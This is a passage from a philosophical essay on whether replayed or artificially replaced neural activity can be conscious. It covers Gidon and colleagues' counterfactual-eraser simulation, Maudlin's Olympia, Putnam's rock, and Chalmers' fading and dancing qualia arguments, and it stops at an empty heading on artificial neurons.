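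A Twitter poll of self-selected respondents is no evidence about consciousness, but it does show at what point people lose the intuition. Surprisingly, most of the drop in support came when the synapses were blocked, even though the neurons had already stopped driving one another when the replay began. Perhaps many people pictured the first replay as extra stimulation in a brain that was otherwise working normally.

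The blog's author has another explanation. Working synapses could store a memory of the second wave, but with them blocked you would remember nothing and would seem to have blacked out. He doubts that something which can't change you is really an experience. That seems too strict, since people forget most of their dreams but presumably still experienced them. One of his readers compares the replay to playing a record of someone making music. The comparison is apt, but it can support either side, because the record produces music without anyone performing. Which side it supports depends on whether experience is more like the sound or the performance.

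Later versions change what the device plays back and where. *The Neural Replay Thought Experiment* varies the physical form of the recorded pattern and addresses intelligence as well as consciousness. Intelligence seems to be the easier case, because a brain under replay would repeat a clever answer even if the question had changed. Whatever the brain experiences, it isn't thinking the problem through.

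The forum post *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* applies the idea to a simulated mind, where recording every step is far easier than in a brain. A computer could calculate each state of the simulation from the one before, or read the same states from a file. Most biological naturalists would deny that either run is conscious, since neither involves living tissue, so the example mainly divides functionalists. Those who care about causal roles will say that only the first run computes anything. The team's own 2025 simulation raises a harder problem for that answer, because it includes a clamp that is ready to inject current but never has to.

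### Replaying pain

Gidon and colleagues point out that the answer at Step 1 would matter for animal research. Suppose neuroscientists studied the circuits behind agonising pain by replaying their recorded activity across an animal's whole brain. If replayed activity is conscious, the animal suffers each time and needs the protection due to any animal in pain. If it is not, the replay is like deep anaesthesia, except that the brain stays active and researchers can study it. The animal might scream and struggle in either case, because the recording would include the signals to its muscles.

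Even a researcher confident that replay is unconscious would have reasons for caution. At least one animal must have felt the pain for the recording to exist. In Step 1, the synapses still release neurotransmitter, which might strengthen some of them and leave the animal fearful or in pain after the clamp is turned off. Any experiment feasible soon would also control only a small part of the brain. The rest would still interact normally, so even if whole-brain replay abolishes experience, this animal might still feel something.

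## Whether activity that never occurs can matter to consciousness

Under whole-brain replay, a device fixes what every neuron does, so a functionalist can say that the experience ends because the neurons no longer act on one another. But suppose the device is on and the brain does exactly what the recording prescribes without any intervention. The device then has nothing to correct, and the neurons drive one another as usual. The device changes only what they would have done if the input had been different. Philosophers call such facts counterfactuals. It seems odd that they would affect what anyone feels, yet many functionalists need them, because without them it is hard to explain why a rock doesn't have a mind.

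### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam argued that any object implements any computation. His proof, which Chalmers (1996) sets out in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, uses a finite-state automaton, a set of states with rules for moving from each one to the next. Suppose the automaton alternates between two states, A and B, so that it runs through ABABABA in seven steps. Now take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical condition twice. Call its condition in the first minute s1, in the second s2, and so on up to s7. Putnam defines A as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B as "s2, s4 or s6". Under these definitions, the rock has gone through ABABABA.

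The method works for any automaton without inputs, however complicated. If running the right automaton were enough for a toothache, the rock would have one. Searle made a similar claim in 1990, saying that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

Chalmers replies that the rock has reproduced only a trace, the sequence of states from a single run. A system implements an automaton only if it *would* follow every rule whenever it was in the relevant state. The rock fails even for the steps it took, because a slight change in its surroundings at 12:03 could have put it in a condition that the mapping doesn't cover. If the automaton also has rules for states C and D, which this run never reached, nothing in the rock corresponds to them. Chalmers says a videotape of his life might go through the right sequence of states, but it could not have gone any other way. Someone who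 is blind, deaf and paralysed is different, because her brain would still respond if a signal reached her visual cortex.

He also finds this requirement too easy to meet. A rock would satisfy it if it contained a clock, which steps through a fixed sequence whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Adding inputs does not fully solve the problem, because anyone who behaved in the right way would still count as running any automaton with that behaviour, provided she carried a dial and a video camera that stored her inputs. He therefore requires the system's state to consist of many separate parts that can vary independently and affect one another according to the rules, as neurons do. Very few physical systems meet this stricter requirement for a complex automaton.

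This excludes the rock, but it makes facts about what never happened part of what it is to run a program. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) says that computation is "counterfactually loaded, while consciousness seems not to be". A toothache, for example, seems to be wholly present while it hurts.

### Five neurons and an idle device

In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum simulate this mismatch in a small model brain. It has five neurons, *a* to *e*, each of which receives signals from three of the others. Two input nodes represent the relay between the eyes and the cortex, one connected to *a* and the other to *b*. Green light activates both nodes, and all five neurons fire. Red light activates only the node for *b*, and blue light only the node for *a*. In either case, only the connected neuron fires, because its signal alone is too weak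 to set off the rest.

The team assumes for the sake of argument that this response to colour is the kind of computation that experience depends on. The argument does not require believing that five simulated neurons see green. A reader who thinks experience needs a global workspace can imagine the same procedure in a network that has one.

They recorded every neuron's voltage under green light and considered two ways of replaying the recording. An overwriting replay imposes the recorded voltage on a neuron regardless of what it is doing. A feedback replay is a voltage clamp, which injects current only when a neuron's voltage departs from the recording. The table shows what the feedback replay does. The team ran it in darkness and under red and green light, and the blue row is inferred by the same reasoning.

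| Input | Neurons that fire, device off | Neurons that fire, device on | Where the device makes up missing input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node (darkness) | None | All five | *a* and *b* |
| One node (red light) | *b* | All five | *a* |
| One node (blue light) | *a* | All five | *b* |
| Both nodes (green light) | All five | All five | Nowhere |

Suppose the four inputs are equally likely. With the device off, each input produces its own firing pattern, so the pattern carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about the input. With the device on, the pattern is always the same, so it carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Yet in the green row, the device injected no current, and the neurons made one another fire just as they would have without it. The team calls such a device a "counterfactual eraser".

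The injected current still carries the missing 2 bits. The last column has four different entries, so anyone who measured the current could work out which light was on. The neurons and the device together still distinguish the colours, although the neurons' firing no longer does. Whether the system has lost the information therefore depends on whether the device counts as part of it.

A network can also lose sensitivity to the light without losing the computation. The team imagines a subject wearing glasses that turn every colour green. Her neurons carry no information about the colours in front of her, but the network is intact and would respond normally if a red signal reached it. The clamp, by contrast, removes the network's ability to respond differently.

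### The conflict, premise by premise

For a computational functionalist, the green row leads to a contradiction:

1. The subject experiences green because her brain carries out the colour computation, and without that computation her experience would be different or absent.
2. A brain carries out that computation only if it would also have responded correctly to red, blue and darkness.
3. With the clamp on, her brain would not have responded correctly to them.
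4. So with the clamp on, her experience is different or absent.
5. Under green light, the clamp leaves her neurons' activity and their effects on one another exactly as they were.
6. If neither the activity nor those effects change, her experience does not change.
7. So with the clamp on, her experience is the same.

The simulation shows that the clamp removes the alternatives without changing the activity, so a functionalist has to give up something else. She could say that a computation doesn't require alternatives, but then she needs another way to exclude the rock. She could say that a device that never intervened has changed what the subject sees. Or she could stop defining the relevant organisation as a computation.

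The contradiction is clearest in a simulation, where a programmer could easily build a clamp that never has to correct anything. In a living brain, such a clamp is an idealisation. Living neurons are noisy, and the same green light would never produce exactly the same voltages twice, so a real clamp would always have something to correct. The team accepts that replay in living tissue would have to cancel the ongoing noise and put the recorded noise back.

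### Olympia

*Computation and Consciousness* (Maudlin, 1989) had reached much the same contradiction with an imagined machine made of clockwork and plumbing. The machine, Klara, runs a program that supposedly produces an experience, such as a toothache. Klara's memory is a row of water troughs, each full or empty. From one particular starting arrangement, Klara goes through a fixed series of steps. Maudlin puts the troughs in the order Klara visits them, using pipes to link duplicates of any trough visited twice. He then replaces Klara with a mechanical arm that travels once along the row, filling some troughs from a hose and knocking the drain plugs out of others. The arm makes every change Klara would have made, but it would do the same whatever the troughs contained, so it isn't computing anything interesting.

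Next he restores the alternatives. He gives each trough a float, chained to a block of wood that jams the gears of a spare copy of Klara. If a trough held something unexpected, its float would move and pull out the block, and that copy would take over at the right step. The arm and all this machinery together make up Olympia, which would respond correctly to any arrangement of the troughs and so is running the program. When the troughs hold what the arm's designer expected, no float moves and every copy of Klara stays still.

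Maudlin argues that three claims cannot all be true:

- Running the right program on the right data is enough for the experience.
- Having the experience requires running some nontrivial program.
- Experience depends on the physical activity going on at the time, so an inert object that affects nothing makes no difference to it.

The arm alone runs no nontrivial program, so it feels nothing. Connecting the idle copies of Klara should give Olympia a toothache, yet the physical activity is the same whether or not they are connected.

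Two variations illustrate the problem. In the first, someone hangs a thin strip of metal between the gears of each copy. The strip touches nothing, but the gears would jam if the block ever came out. Olympia then no longer has the alternatives, so a computational functionalist must say that her toothache has gone. In the second, the chains slowly rust over many runs. Once they are too weak to pull out a block, the functionalist must say that the toothache has stopped, although no chain has ever moved.

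Klein points out in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that Maudlin's argument differs from the rock argument. Maudlin assumes that the right requirement about counterfactuals does exclude rocks, and argues that the requirement itself causes the trouble, so a reply to Putnam's rock argument doesn't answer Maudlin's.

An idle clamp resembles the metal strip, since both remove alternatives without affecting what happens. But the clamp poses a harder problem for functionalists who care about causal structure. Maudlin thinks that Olympia doesn't undermine causal-role functionalism, because the idle machinery plays no causal role in what she does. These functionalists can say that the arm feels nothing, with or without the spare copies, because it lacks Klara's structure. That reply isn't available for the clamped network, whose neurons do make one another fire.

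### Deleting the unused branches

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, imagines a robot that looks at a red square and whose program supposedly gives it an experience of red. An engineer then deletes, one at a time, the branches of the program that this input never uses. If the unused branches matter to the experience, it must fade or stop at some point, even though the robot performs exactly the same steps throughout. Bishop finds that implausible and concludes that the fully stripped robot has the same experience as the original. He also concludes that, since a rock can match the stripped robot's sequence of states under Putnam's mapping, functionalism makes nearly everything conscious.

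Chalmers objected that the stripped robot, unlike the original, is insensitive to its input. Bishop replies with a robot whose image memory is stuck on a picture of the red square. It would report red whatever stood in front of it, but its program runs as before, so presumably its experience is unaffected. This repeats the case of the green glasses and doesn't help Bishop much, because the stuck robot's program, unlike the stripped robot's, would still respond if the picture in its memory changed.

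The step from the stripped robot to the rock is weaker still. The robot's parts cause each new state by acting on one another, while the rock just has a series of conditions that somebody has labelled. A functionalist could agree that deleting the branches does not affect the robot's consciousness and still deny that the rock feels anything, provided she can explain how the robot differs from the rock without mentioning the deleted branches.

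### Replies on which she still sees green

Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, thinks that Maudlin confuses a program with a particular calculation. She imagines a multiplying machine that only ever receives zero and some other number. It always gives zero, and the parts that would work out other products never move. We need those parts to say that the machine is running a multiplication program, but nobody concludes that multiplication can't be computed. Multiplying seven by zero on one occasion depends only on what the machine does then. Likewise, she argues, having a particular experience depends only on current activity, whereas being a conscious system also depends on what the system would do with other inputs.

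On this view the subject under the clamp still sees green, though she is temporarily not a conscious system. The result is consistent but hard to accept. Hardcastle says that if the wind briefly blew the leaves in her yard into a pattern that mimicked her brain state on waking, the leaves would have a phenomenal state for that moment. By the same reasoning, Maudlin's arm has a toothache without any spare copies of Klara. If an experience is something it is like for the system that has it, an experience that belongs to no conscious system is difficult even to describe. And if patterns of leaves can have experiences, the counterfactual requirement no longer rules out the cases that functionalists wanted it to exclude.

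Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, changes the account of implementation instead. He argues that the conflict arises because consciousness depends on activity, while computation as usually defined depends on structure, including structure that does nothing. On his account, computational activity depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that carries it out. Idle parts elsewhere are unnecessary, so a system can implement a program for some inputs and not for others.

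This suggests that the clamped neurons are still disposed to respond to their inputs in the usual way, although the device would stop them from doing so. Similarly, a wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if someone dropped the box. If the neurons' own dispositions are what count, the computation continues and the subject sees green.

Gary Bartlett argued in 2012 that Klein's account fails to save computational theories of experience, which he sees as facing either the rock objection or Maudlin's argument. If each part needs only the disposition to do what it actually does on this run, a row of dominoes could implement a long stretch of a program, since each domino is disposed to knock over the next. If the parts need further dispositions, some of those will go unused, and Maudlin can again ask why unused dispositions should matter to an experience such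 as a toothache.

A functionalist can also say that experience depends on neurons actually making one another fire, rather than on computation. On this view, overwriting replay ends the experience and an idle clamp doesn't affect it. This seems the most attractive reply, but it needs an account of causation that doesn't depend on what would have happened otherwise. On the simplest version of David Lewis's counterfactual analysis, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Under the clamp, neuron *b* would have fired even if its inputs had stayed silent, because the device would have stepped in, so by this test its inputs didn't cause it to fire. The 2025 paper avoids this result by adopting a mechanistic view, on which causation depends on the process that actually led from one event to the other. Ordinary judgement supports that choice. If a gunman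 kills someone while a second gunman waits in case he misses, we still think the first caused the death.

### Replies on which an idle device changes her experience

Other functionalists may accept the strange conclusion. The clamp is a physical object connected to every neuron, and switching on a red light would show that it has changed the network's organisation. The 2025 paper makes this point by redescribing the experiment as a Turing machine, a simple model computer that follows a table of rules. The feedback replay in effect becomes part of the table, even on a run in which it corrects nothing. How much the replay changes depends on how many of the machine's possible states the recorded run uses. If the run uses only a few, the team thinks the experience might be severely diminished or even abolished.

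Maudlin answered a version of this reply with the example of a pinball machine. If someone removes a few pins that the ball never touches, the ball takes exactly the same path, and the physical explanation of its path is also the same. The pins affect only where the ball could have gone. So a functionalist who gives this reply can't say that the physical process has changed, and has to say that experience depends on more than that process. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* notes, in discussing work by Fekete and Edelman, that she then has to explain how unrealised possibilities contribute to experience.

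The conclusion also applies to closed-loop implants, such as one that stimulates the brain only when brain activity strays outside a set range. If alternatives matter, this implant changes its user's functional organisation even on a day when it never delivers a pulse. Today's implants affect too few neurons, too crudely, for this to imply any large change in experience. But the user could not report even a large change, because while the implant is idle, her brain activity and speech are exactly what they would have been without it.

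The team compares its device with one that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined in 1969. Jones has decided to commit an immoral act, and an implant in his brain will force him to do it if he changes his mind. He never does, so the implant stays inactive. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible, because he acted voluntarily even though he could not have done otherwise. If the implant were a counterfactual eraser instead, a functionalist who accepts the strange conclusion may have to say that Jones acted voluntarily with little or no experience of doing so. Responsibility and experience could depend on different things, but the case shows that people readily ignore a device that never acts.

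Kanai and Ma try to say which alternatives count. A mere trace has too few, and in Olympia inactive structure carries them. They exclude both cases by requiring that the division of a system into parts be intrinsic to it. Maudlin had ended with a similar suggestion, that the physical activity itself must directly support the counterfactuals. This requirement deals well with Olympia, whose arm carries out all the activity while other machinery holds its alternatives. It doesn't settle the case of the clamp, where the active neurons have the right alternatives but something outside them blocks these. The verdict again depends on whether the device falls inside the system's boundary.

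Integrated information theory (IIT) reaches the strange conclusion by a different route, because it measures consciousness by what a system's parts could do to one another. The clamp greatly reduces the range of states that the neurons can bring about, and therefore greatly reduces Φ. The 2025 paper treats the clamp as outside the network, because the clamp reacts much faster than neurons and responds to tiny changes in voltage. It grants that the simulation is no formal challenge to IIT, since the clamp changes what the system is even though it preserves what the system does. Proponents of IIT can therefore explain why an idle device would matter, which computational functionalists find harder. But IIT's proponents have to accept that switching on an amplifier that never delivers current could end someone's experience.

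### Two papers, two verdicts on the workspace

In 2022, Gidon and colleagues found nothing in global workspace theory to rule out a conscious replay. In 2025, they used the same theory as a leading example of functionalism, but concluded that, for a functionalist, replay changes or removes the experience. In the first paper, they ask whether neural activity causes consciousness, and they describe the workspace by its activity: widespread broadcasting, sudden "ignition" and self-sustaining firing, all of which a recording can reproduce. In the second, they instead define a computation by its inputs, its outputs and the rules for moving between states, and replay reduces those rules to a single fixed sequence.

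Both verdicts are reasonable, given what each paper takes the theory to be about, but a workspace theorist has to choose between them. If she treats broadcasting as a pattern of activity, she must accept that replay could be conscious, perhaps even in scattered neurons. If she treats it as a computation, she must accept that an idle clamp can alter experience. She could instead require that specialised systems actually receive and use the content. The experience would then end under overwriting replay and continue under an idle clamp. But the theory usually says that a conscious content is *available* to memory, speech and planning, and content can be available without being used. A theorist who means this literally is already committed to some counterfactuals about what those systems could do with the content.

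The choice could eventually matter for visual implants. Gidon and colleagues point out that if experience requires neurons to affect one another, an implant can usefully control only so much of the brain. Beyond that limit, adding electrodes would make vision poorer, because the stimulation would stop the neurons from influencing each other. A device that corrected only the neurons that had gone wrong might avoid this problem if only actual influence matters, but it would not if the lost alternatives matter too.

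### Natural counterfactuals

The 2025 paper ends by suggesting that experience may depend on "natural counterfactuals" instead of computational ones. A brain and a microprocessor might carry out the same computation under normal conditions, yet respond quite differently to a change in temperature, acidity or pressure. These responses are properties of the material, and the team argues that nobody could remove them without altering the brain's physical structure or dynamics.

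This helps biological naturalists less than it may seem to. The clamp leaves the neurons' molecules as they were, but it would also cancel any effect of heat or acidity on their voltage. If warming the brain slightly would have made neuron *b* fire early, the clamp would prevent that, just as it prevents the normal response to red light. A biological naturalist can answer that *b* still has its natural tendency to fire early and that the clamp only blocks it. But a functionalist can then say the same about the response to red, as Klein's account allows. Natural counterfactuals give biology an advantage only if the ones that matter are not electrical, such as how the chemistry inside a cell would respond to heat, and the simulation provides no reason to think that those are the ones that matter.

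Many biological naturalists don't need this way out, because they never relied on counterfactuals to exclude the rock, which has no synapses, metabolism or brain rhythms. If Block's candidate is correct, consciousness depends on the switching between electrical and chemical signals, which continues under an idle clamp. The large-scale rhythms that Godfrey-Smith emphasises continue too, so both can say that the subject still sees green. The case is harder for Searle, because a causal *power* is something a thing can do, and for Seth, because a cell maintains itself partly by adjusting when its surroundings change. The clamp would prevent some of those adjustments, though most of the cell's metabolism would continue.

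The team notes that researchers could repeat the experiment with five living neurons in a dish, recording their activity and replaying it into the same cells. They would expect the alternatives to disappear as they did in the simulation. Researchers could confirm that with electrodes, but could not detect whether any experience had changed.

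## Replacing neurons with artificial parts one by one

Case D reverses whole-brain replay. Artificial parts replace the living cells but respond to their neighbours and affect them as the old tissue did. Functionalists can therefore expect experience to survive. Anyone who thinks experience needs living tissue should expect it to disappear, and philosophers have challenged that view by imagining a gradual replacement. If a surgeon replaces one neuron at a time, then on that view experience must disappear either at a particular neuron or over some part of the operation, and both are hard to describe convincingly.

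### Pylyshyn, Moravec and Searle

In 1980 Zenon Pylyshyn answered Searle's Chinese room by imagining that chips replace your brain cells a few at a time, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaces. Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, quotes his prediction that you would "just keep right on speaking exactly as you are doing now". Pylyshyn added that, if Searle was right, you would eventually stop meaning anything by what you said. Later writers applied the same thought experiment to experience.

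In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a brain operation that the patient judges herself. A robot surgeon writes a program that simulates a thin layer of her brain, and she holds a button that switches between the layer and the simulation. Once she is satisfied that she can't tell them apart, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the layer and starts on the next. Moravec thought she would end up as a mind in a computer. But she would approve a good enough simulation whether or not it was conscious.

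In *Qualitative Experience in Machines*, Lycan describes Henrietta, whose nervous system is being destroyed by a virus. Surgeons replace it bit by bit with tiny devices, and she goes on describing her inner life as vividly as before. Lycan argues that anyone who thinks she no longer feels anything must say which operation ended her feeling. He adds that if she has died, she can still say which hymns she wants at her funeral. He accepts that the line between feeling and not feeling may be vague, and claims only that his opponent needs a reason to draw one.

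Searle considered several outcomes in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), including gradual paralysis. In the best-known one, the patient's experience shrinks while her behaviour stays the same. Doctors hold up a red object. She wants to cry out that she is going blind, but she hears her own voice say that she sees something red.

### Fading qualia

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, turned the story into an argument. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. He assumes that the chips preserve the brain's functional organisation in fine detail: its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each state depends on earlier ones. He then starts from the view he wants to refute:

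1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of a conscious person, with the same organisation, has no experience.
2. A series of intermediate people connects the two. Each has one more chip than the last, and all of them have the same organisation and behave alike.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience either vanishes all at once or fades.
4. It does not vanish all at once, because replacing a single neuron would then remove a whole field of experience.
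5. If it fades, someone in the middle is conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
6. Rational conscious beings whose faculties are working are not that wrong.
7. So the duplicate has experience after all.

Joe, the person in the middle, is at a basketball game. He praises the players' bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences tepid pink and murky brown. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a slight twinge. When people fall asleep, their functioning fades along with their experience, but Joe can still tell apart shades that look the same to him.

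Searle's patient, by contrast, knows she is going blind. Chalmers replies that nothing in her head could hold that knowledge. Her remaining neurons behave as they would have without the operation, when they would have helped support the belief that all was well, and Searle would be unlikely to say that the chips have a new belief. This reply works even if beliefs depend on biology. Removing neurons might take beliefs away, but it is hard to see how it could produce horror and a wish to cry out while the remaining neurons fire just as they would have otherwise.

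Chalmers argues for a weaker claim than full functionalism. He concludes that, in our universe, the laws of nature ensure that the right organisation always comes with experience. Experience could still be something more than organisation, so a reader could accept all seven steps and still deny that having an experience just is filling a causal role.

### Could a rational person be so wrong?

People are sometimes badly wrong about their own experience. In Anton syndrome, for example, blind patients insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that such patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's is not. Ned Block disputes this (discussed in Mogensen 2025, *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*). He argues that the processes Joe uses to judge his experience are misfiring, which sounds like a pathology. Joe counts as healthy only if health just means normal functional organisation, which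 Block does not grant.

Schwitzgebel thinks gradual replacement may be a case where we should expect introspection to fail, since the chips guarantee the same reports whether or not the person's experience changes.

The premise that rational people are not so wrong about their own experiences is a generalisation from people with living brains. It applies to Joe only if organisation alone keeps our judgements about experience accurate. A biological naturalist can deny that it does. But if Joe would call the uniforms bright red whatever he experienced, the brightness of our own experiences seems to do little to explain why we call them bright. Most people believe they say a headache is bad because it feels bad, and she would have to explain how that could still be true.

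### The half-replaced brain

Experience might instead vanish at a single replacement. Chalmers objects that no known law of nature is so abrupt, and that a surgeon could make experience blink on and off by swapping one neuron back and forth. But blinking may not be absurd in itself. Mogensen points to a serious hypothesis that ordinary experience already comes in separate frames, and that we don't notice the gaps between them because we aren't conscious during them.

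In 2024 Sebastián and Martínez proposed a mathematical model of sudden loss, which Mogensen describes. The vividness of experience, *H*, changes over time according to this equation:

d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵

Here *L* tracks the number of active neurons, on a scale that can fall below zero. Vividness is steady when the right-hand side equals zero, which happens at *H* = 0 and wherever *H*² = ½(1 ± √(1 + 4*L*)). While *L* is above −¼, the larger solution is stable and experience can remain vivid. Below −¼ the square root has no real value, so the vivid state no longer exists and *H* falls from about 0.7 to 0. Losing one neuron could push *L* below −¼. Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason to think vividness obeys such an equation. *H* also passes through every value in between as it falls, so Joe would still fade, however briefly.

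Mogensen prefers to say that halfway through the replacement, it is indeterminate whether Joe still has his original vivid experience, though he definitely does not have a duller one. Similarly, if admirers of a bronze statue of Aristotle replace it with gold, one tiny piece at a time, at some stage it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. Suppose that an experience is a particular brain-wide pattern of neural activity. The pattern stays the same as the chips go in, but it becomes indeterminate whether it is still a pattern of *brain* activity. So no one is definitely both conscious and wrong about what he experiences at any stage.

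This is a good response for a biological naturalist who can accept borderline cases of consciousness. Searle, like some other philosophers, rejects such cases, so he can't use it. Mogensen replies to these philosophers that life developed in small steps from single cells to people, which makes it hard to believe in a sharp line between conscious and unconscious creatures.

Some philosophers think that even vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. They would have to say that one particular neuron makes the difference, and Mogensen also offers them a comparison. If you write a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks repeatedly, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter until there is no sentence left, but the socks it describes never get paler. Similarly, Joe's experience might represent bright uniforms until whatever carries it is too degraded to represent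 anything.

The order of replacement also matters. If the surgeon starts with all the neurons that process vision, it seems natural to expect Joe to lose one kind of experience, as Searle's patient does. Joe would then be blind without noticing, and the argument against fading would apply again. To avoid this, Mogensen has to assume that the rest of the brain's activity produces experience only as part of the whole pattern. Surprisingly, if what Joe has left still counts as a brain, he sees as well as ever, even though his visual cortex contains no living neurons. If it is unclear whether it counts as a brain, it is equally unclear whether he feels pain from his headache, although only the neurons for vision were replaced.

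A biological naturalist's prediction should therefore depend on which process she thinks matters. Block's candidate is the switching between electrical and chemical signals, which happens at individual synapses. Chips would remove it piece by piece, so a patient with an artificial visual cortex might lose only her visual experience. Godfrey-Smith emphasises large-scale rhythms that involve the whole brain. Chips that did not contribute to these rhythms might dim all her experience together, or have little effect until the rhythms collapsed.

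Douglas Long, commenting on Lycan's essay, bases mental states on the needs and interests of a living creature. He thinks Henrietta might keep hers even if surgeons replaced her whole central nervous system, as long as the replacement controlled a living body. If they replaced her body too, he would deny that the resulting machine had feelings. So a view that ties the mind to life is compatible in principle with a brain made entirely of chips.

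Functionalists hold that exact replacement leaves Joe as conscious as before, but they can allow partial consciousness if the chips are imperfect. Lycan, a functionalist, holds that awareness is vague and comes in degrees. A workspace that reached only some of its usual processes might be a borderline case, but the patient's abilities would also suffer, so other people could detect that something was wrong.

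Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that the amount of Joe's experience might shrink while it stayed just as vivid, in the way that there is less pain when fewer people are in pain. Mogensen argues that if the quality of the experience stays the same through the whole series of replacements, the silicon duplicate is conscious, and if it stays the same only until the final replacement, experience vanishes suddenly after all.

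### Dancing qualia

The fading argument leaves open the possibility that a silicon duplicate is conscious but has different experiences, for instance seeing blue where the original person sees red. The people between them might see intermediate colours without being wrong about how vivid or varied their experience was. Against this possibility, Chalmers uses a switch much like Moravec's button:

1. Suppose that a person and her silicon duplicate look at the same apple, and she experiences red while the duplicate experiences blue.
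2. Divide the series between them into ten equal steps. Ten unnoticeable changes cannot add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least one step makes a noticeable difference while replacing only a tenth of the brain.
3. Take the person just before that step and install a silicon copy of that tenth as a backup. Both circuits receive the same signals, and a switch determines which of them affects the rest of the brain.
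4. Each flip of the switch then changes how the apple looks to her.
5. Her organisation is the same in both positions, so she notices nothing.
6. A rational person who is paying attention would notice so large a change.
7. So the person and her duplicate do not differ in experience.

Chalmers limits the replacement to a small part of the brain because switching half of it might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with the new one. He admits the argument does not rule out very slight shifts in shade, or changes at the edge of vision that the person isn't attending to. He also expects a real volunteer would report no change, but he does not think this would prove that the experience had stayed the same.

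He also warns that if the material matters, our colours may be dancing already, because the molecules in our brains change constantly. This is a problem for anyone who thinks every physical difference can alter experience, but less so for Block. His candidate process continues throughout those changes, so colours should stay stable as long as the synapses work normally.

In *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima say that the argument uses a term in two senses. The word "notice" can certainly be read in two ways. If noticing means judging that the apple has changed, she would have to compare how it looks with how she remembers it looking. That comparison depends on the organisation that the switch preserves, so the case guarantees that she won't judge that anything has changed. If noticing only requires that the apple now looks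 blue to her, she does notice, but she cannot think or say so. An opponent has to accept this gap between experience and thought, which is strange, though not obviously stranger than Joe's case. Chalmers originally thought the dancing qualia argument was the more powerful of his two arguments, but according to Mogensen he now considers the fading argument stronger.

### Would a true duplicate have to be alive?

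Both arguments need a chip that does a neuron's job exactly. Cao doubts that anyone could build one without building another neuron. As Schwitzgebel summarises the biology, a neuron's membrane has tens of thousands of ion channels, which respond to different chemicals. Nitric oxide passes straight through membranes and acts on structures inside the cell. Blood and glia also deliver chemicals that affect firing. Many changes inside a neuron build up without immediately causing a spike. Cao thinks a replacement must copy these changes too, because they alter how the cell will respond later.

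A chip could in principle calculate all this chemistry, but it would also have to keep up with the living cells around it. Cao notes that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. An engineer also couldn't copy the neuron's signals and leave out the processes that keep it alive, because ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries messages between them.

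Pelczar distinguishes Cao's position from Block's. Block thinks that biology contributes something beyond function, while Cao thinks that only biology can perform the functions. Cao compares the silicon duplicate to a green brain. A brain's colour has no function, but probably no collection of green materials could do everything that brain tissue does, so a green duplicate is probably impossible.

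Her argument is compatible with the principle that systems with the same organisation have the same experience. Chalmers says that if silicon cannot copy what neurons do, silicon systems are irrelevant to his principle. But in that case the principle would be much less useful for hybrids, because it would not apply to any chip that engineers could make.

One reply is that a replacement need not copy everything. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* argues that a duplicate has to share only the causal powers relevant to what we want to explain, as a total artificial heart does. The paper contrasts duplication with simulation using a simple model of a forest fire. A laptop can simulate the fire with electric charges, but a board of matches that set one another alight duplicates it, because the matches really burn and heat spreads between them.

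Applying this standard to the brain requires a model that specifies what is relevant. The paper uses one by Izhikevich and Edelman, with a million neurons and half a billion synapses. A duplicate relative to that model would need these features:

- parts with the electrical properties of neurons and synapses
- voltages that spike
- dynamics based on the transport of ions
- synapses that depend on dopamine and enzymes
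- connections that change over both short and long periods
- the right wiring between the parts

An ordinary digital chip fails this test because it moves no ions. Some existing hardware might pass if the test used a much simpler model, in which a neuron only adds up weighted inputs. The reply to Cao therefore succeeds only if we know which model includes everything relevant, and nobody knows that for consciousness.

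Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about copying very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because far fewer functions then matter. The memory prosthesis in case C is arguably an example. She also quotes a counterargument from Mazviita Chirimuuta. Living systems keep their overall pattern of activity despite constant small disturbances, as a tornado keeps its spiral shape, so an artificial part could perhaps preserve the pattern without copying each disturbance. Cao doubts that brains have patterns of this kind that other materials could reproduce.

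In *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future*, Schneider and Mandik consider replacing whole brain regions or minicolumns, narrow columns of roughly a hundred neurons in the cortex. At this scale, an engineer might match a region's output signals without copying what each neuron inside it did. That would make the task easier, but it would weaken the argument from fading qualia, which depends on preserving the organisation in fine detail.

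Schneider and Mandik also deny that we can assume a chip would match the function of the tissue it replaces. If the chip failed to support the part of experience that the tissue supported, they expect the patient to show it, as people with brain injuries do. They call this a substitution failure, and Schneider has proposed a test of machine consciousness based on it. Years of such failures would be some evidence that silicon is unsuitable, although engineers might just have missed something. Their expectation is reasonable for an imperfect chip, but a chip that sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals the tissue would have sent can't also signal that experience is missing.

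### Artificial neurons so far

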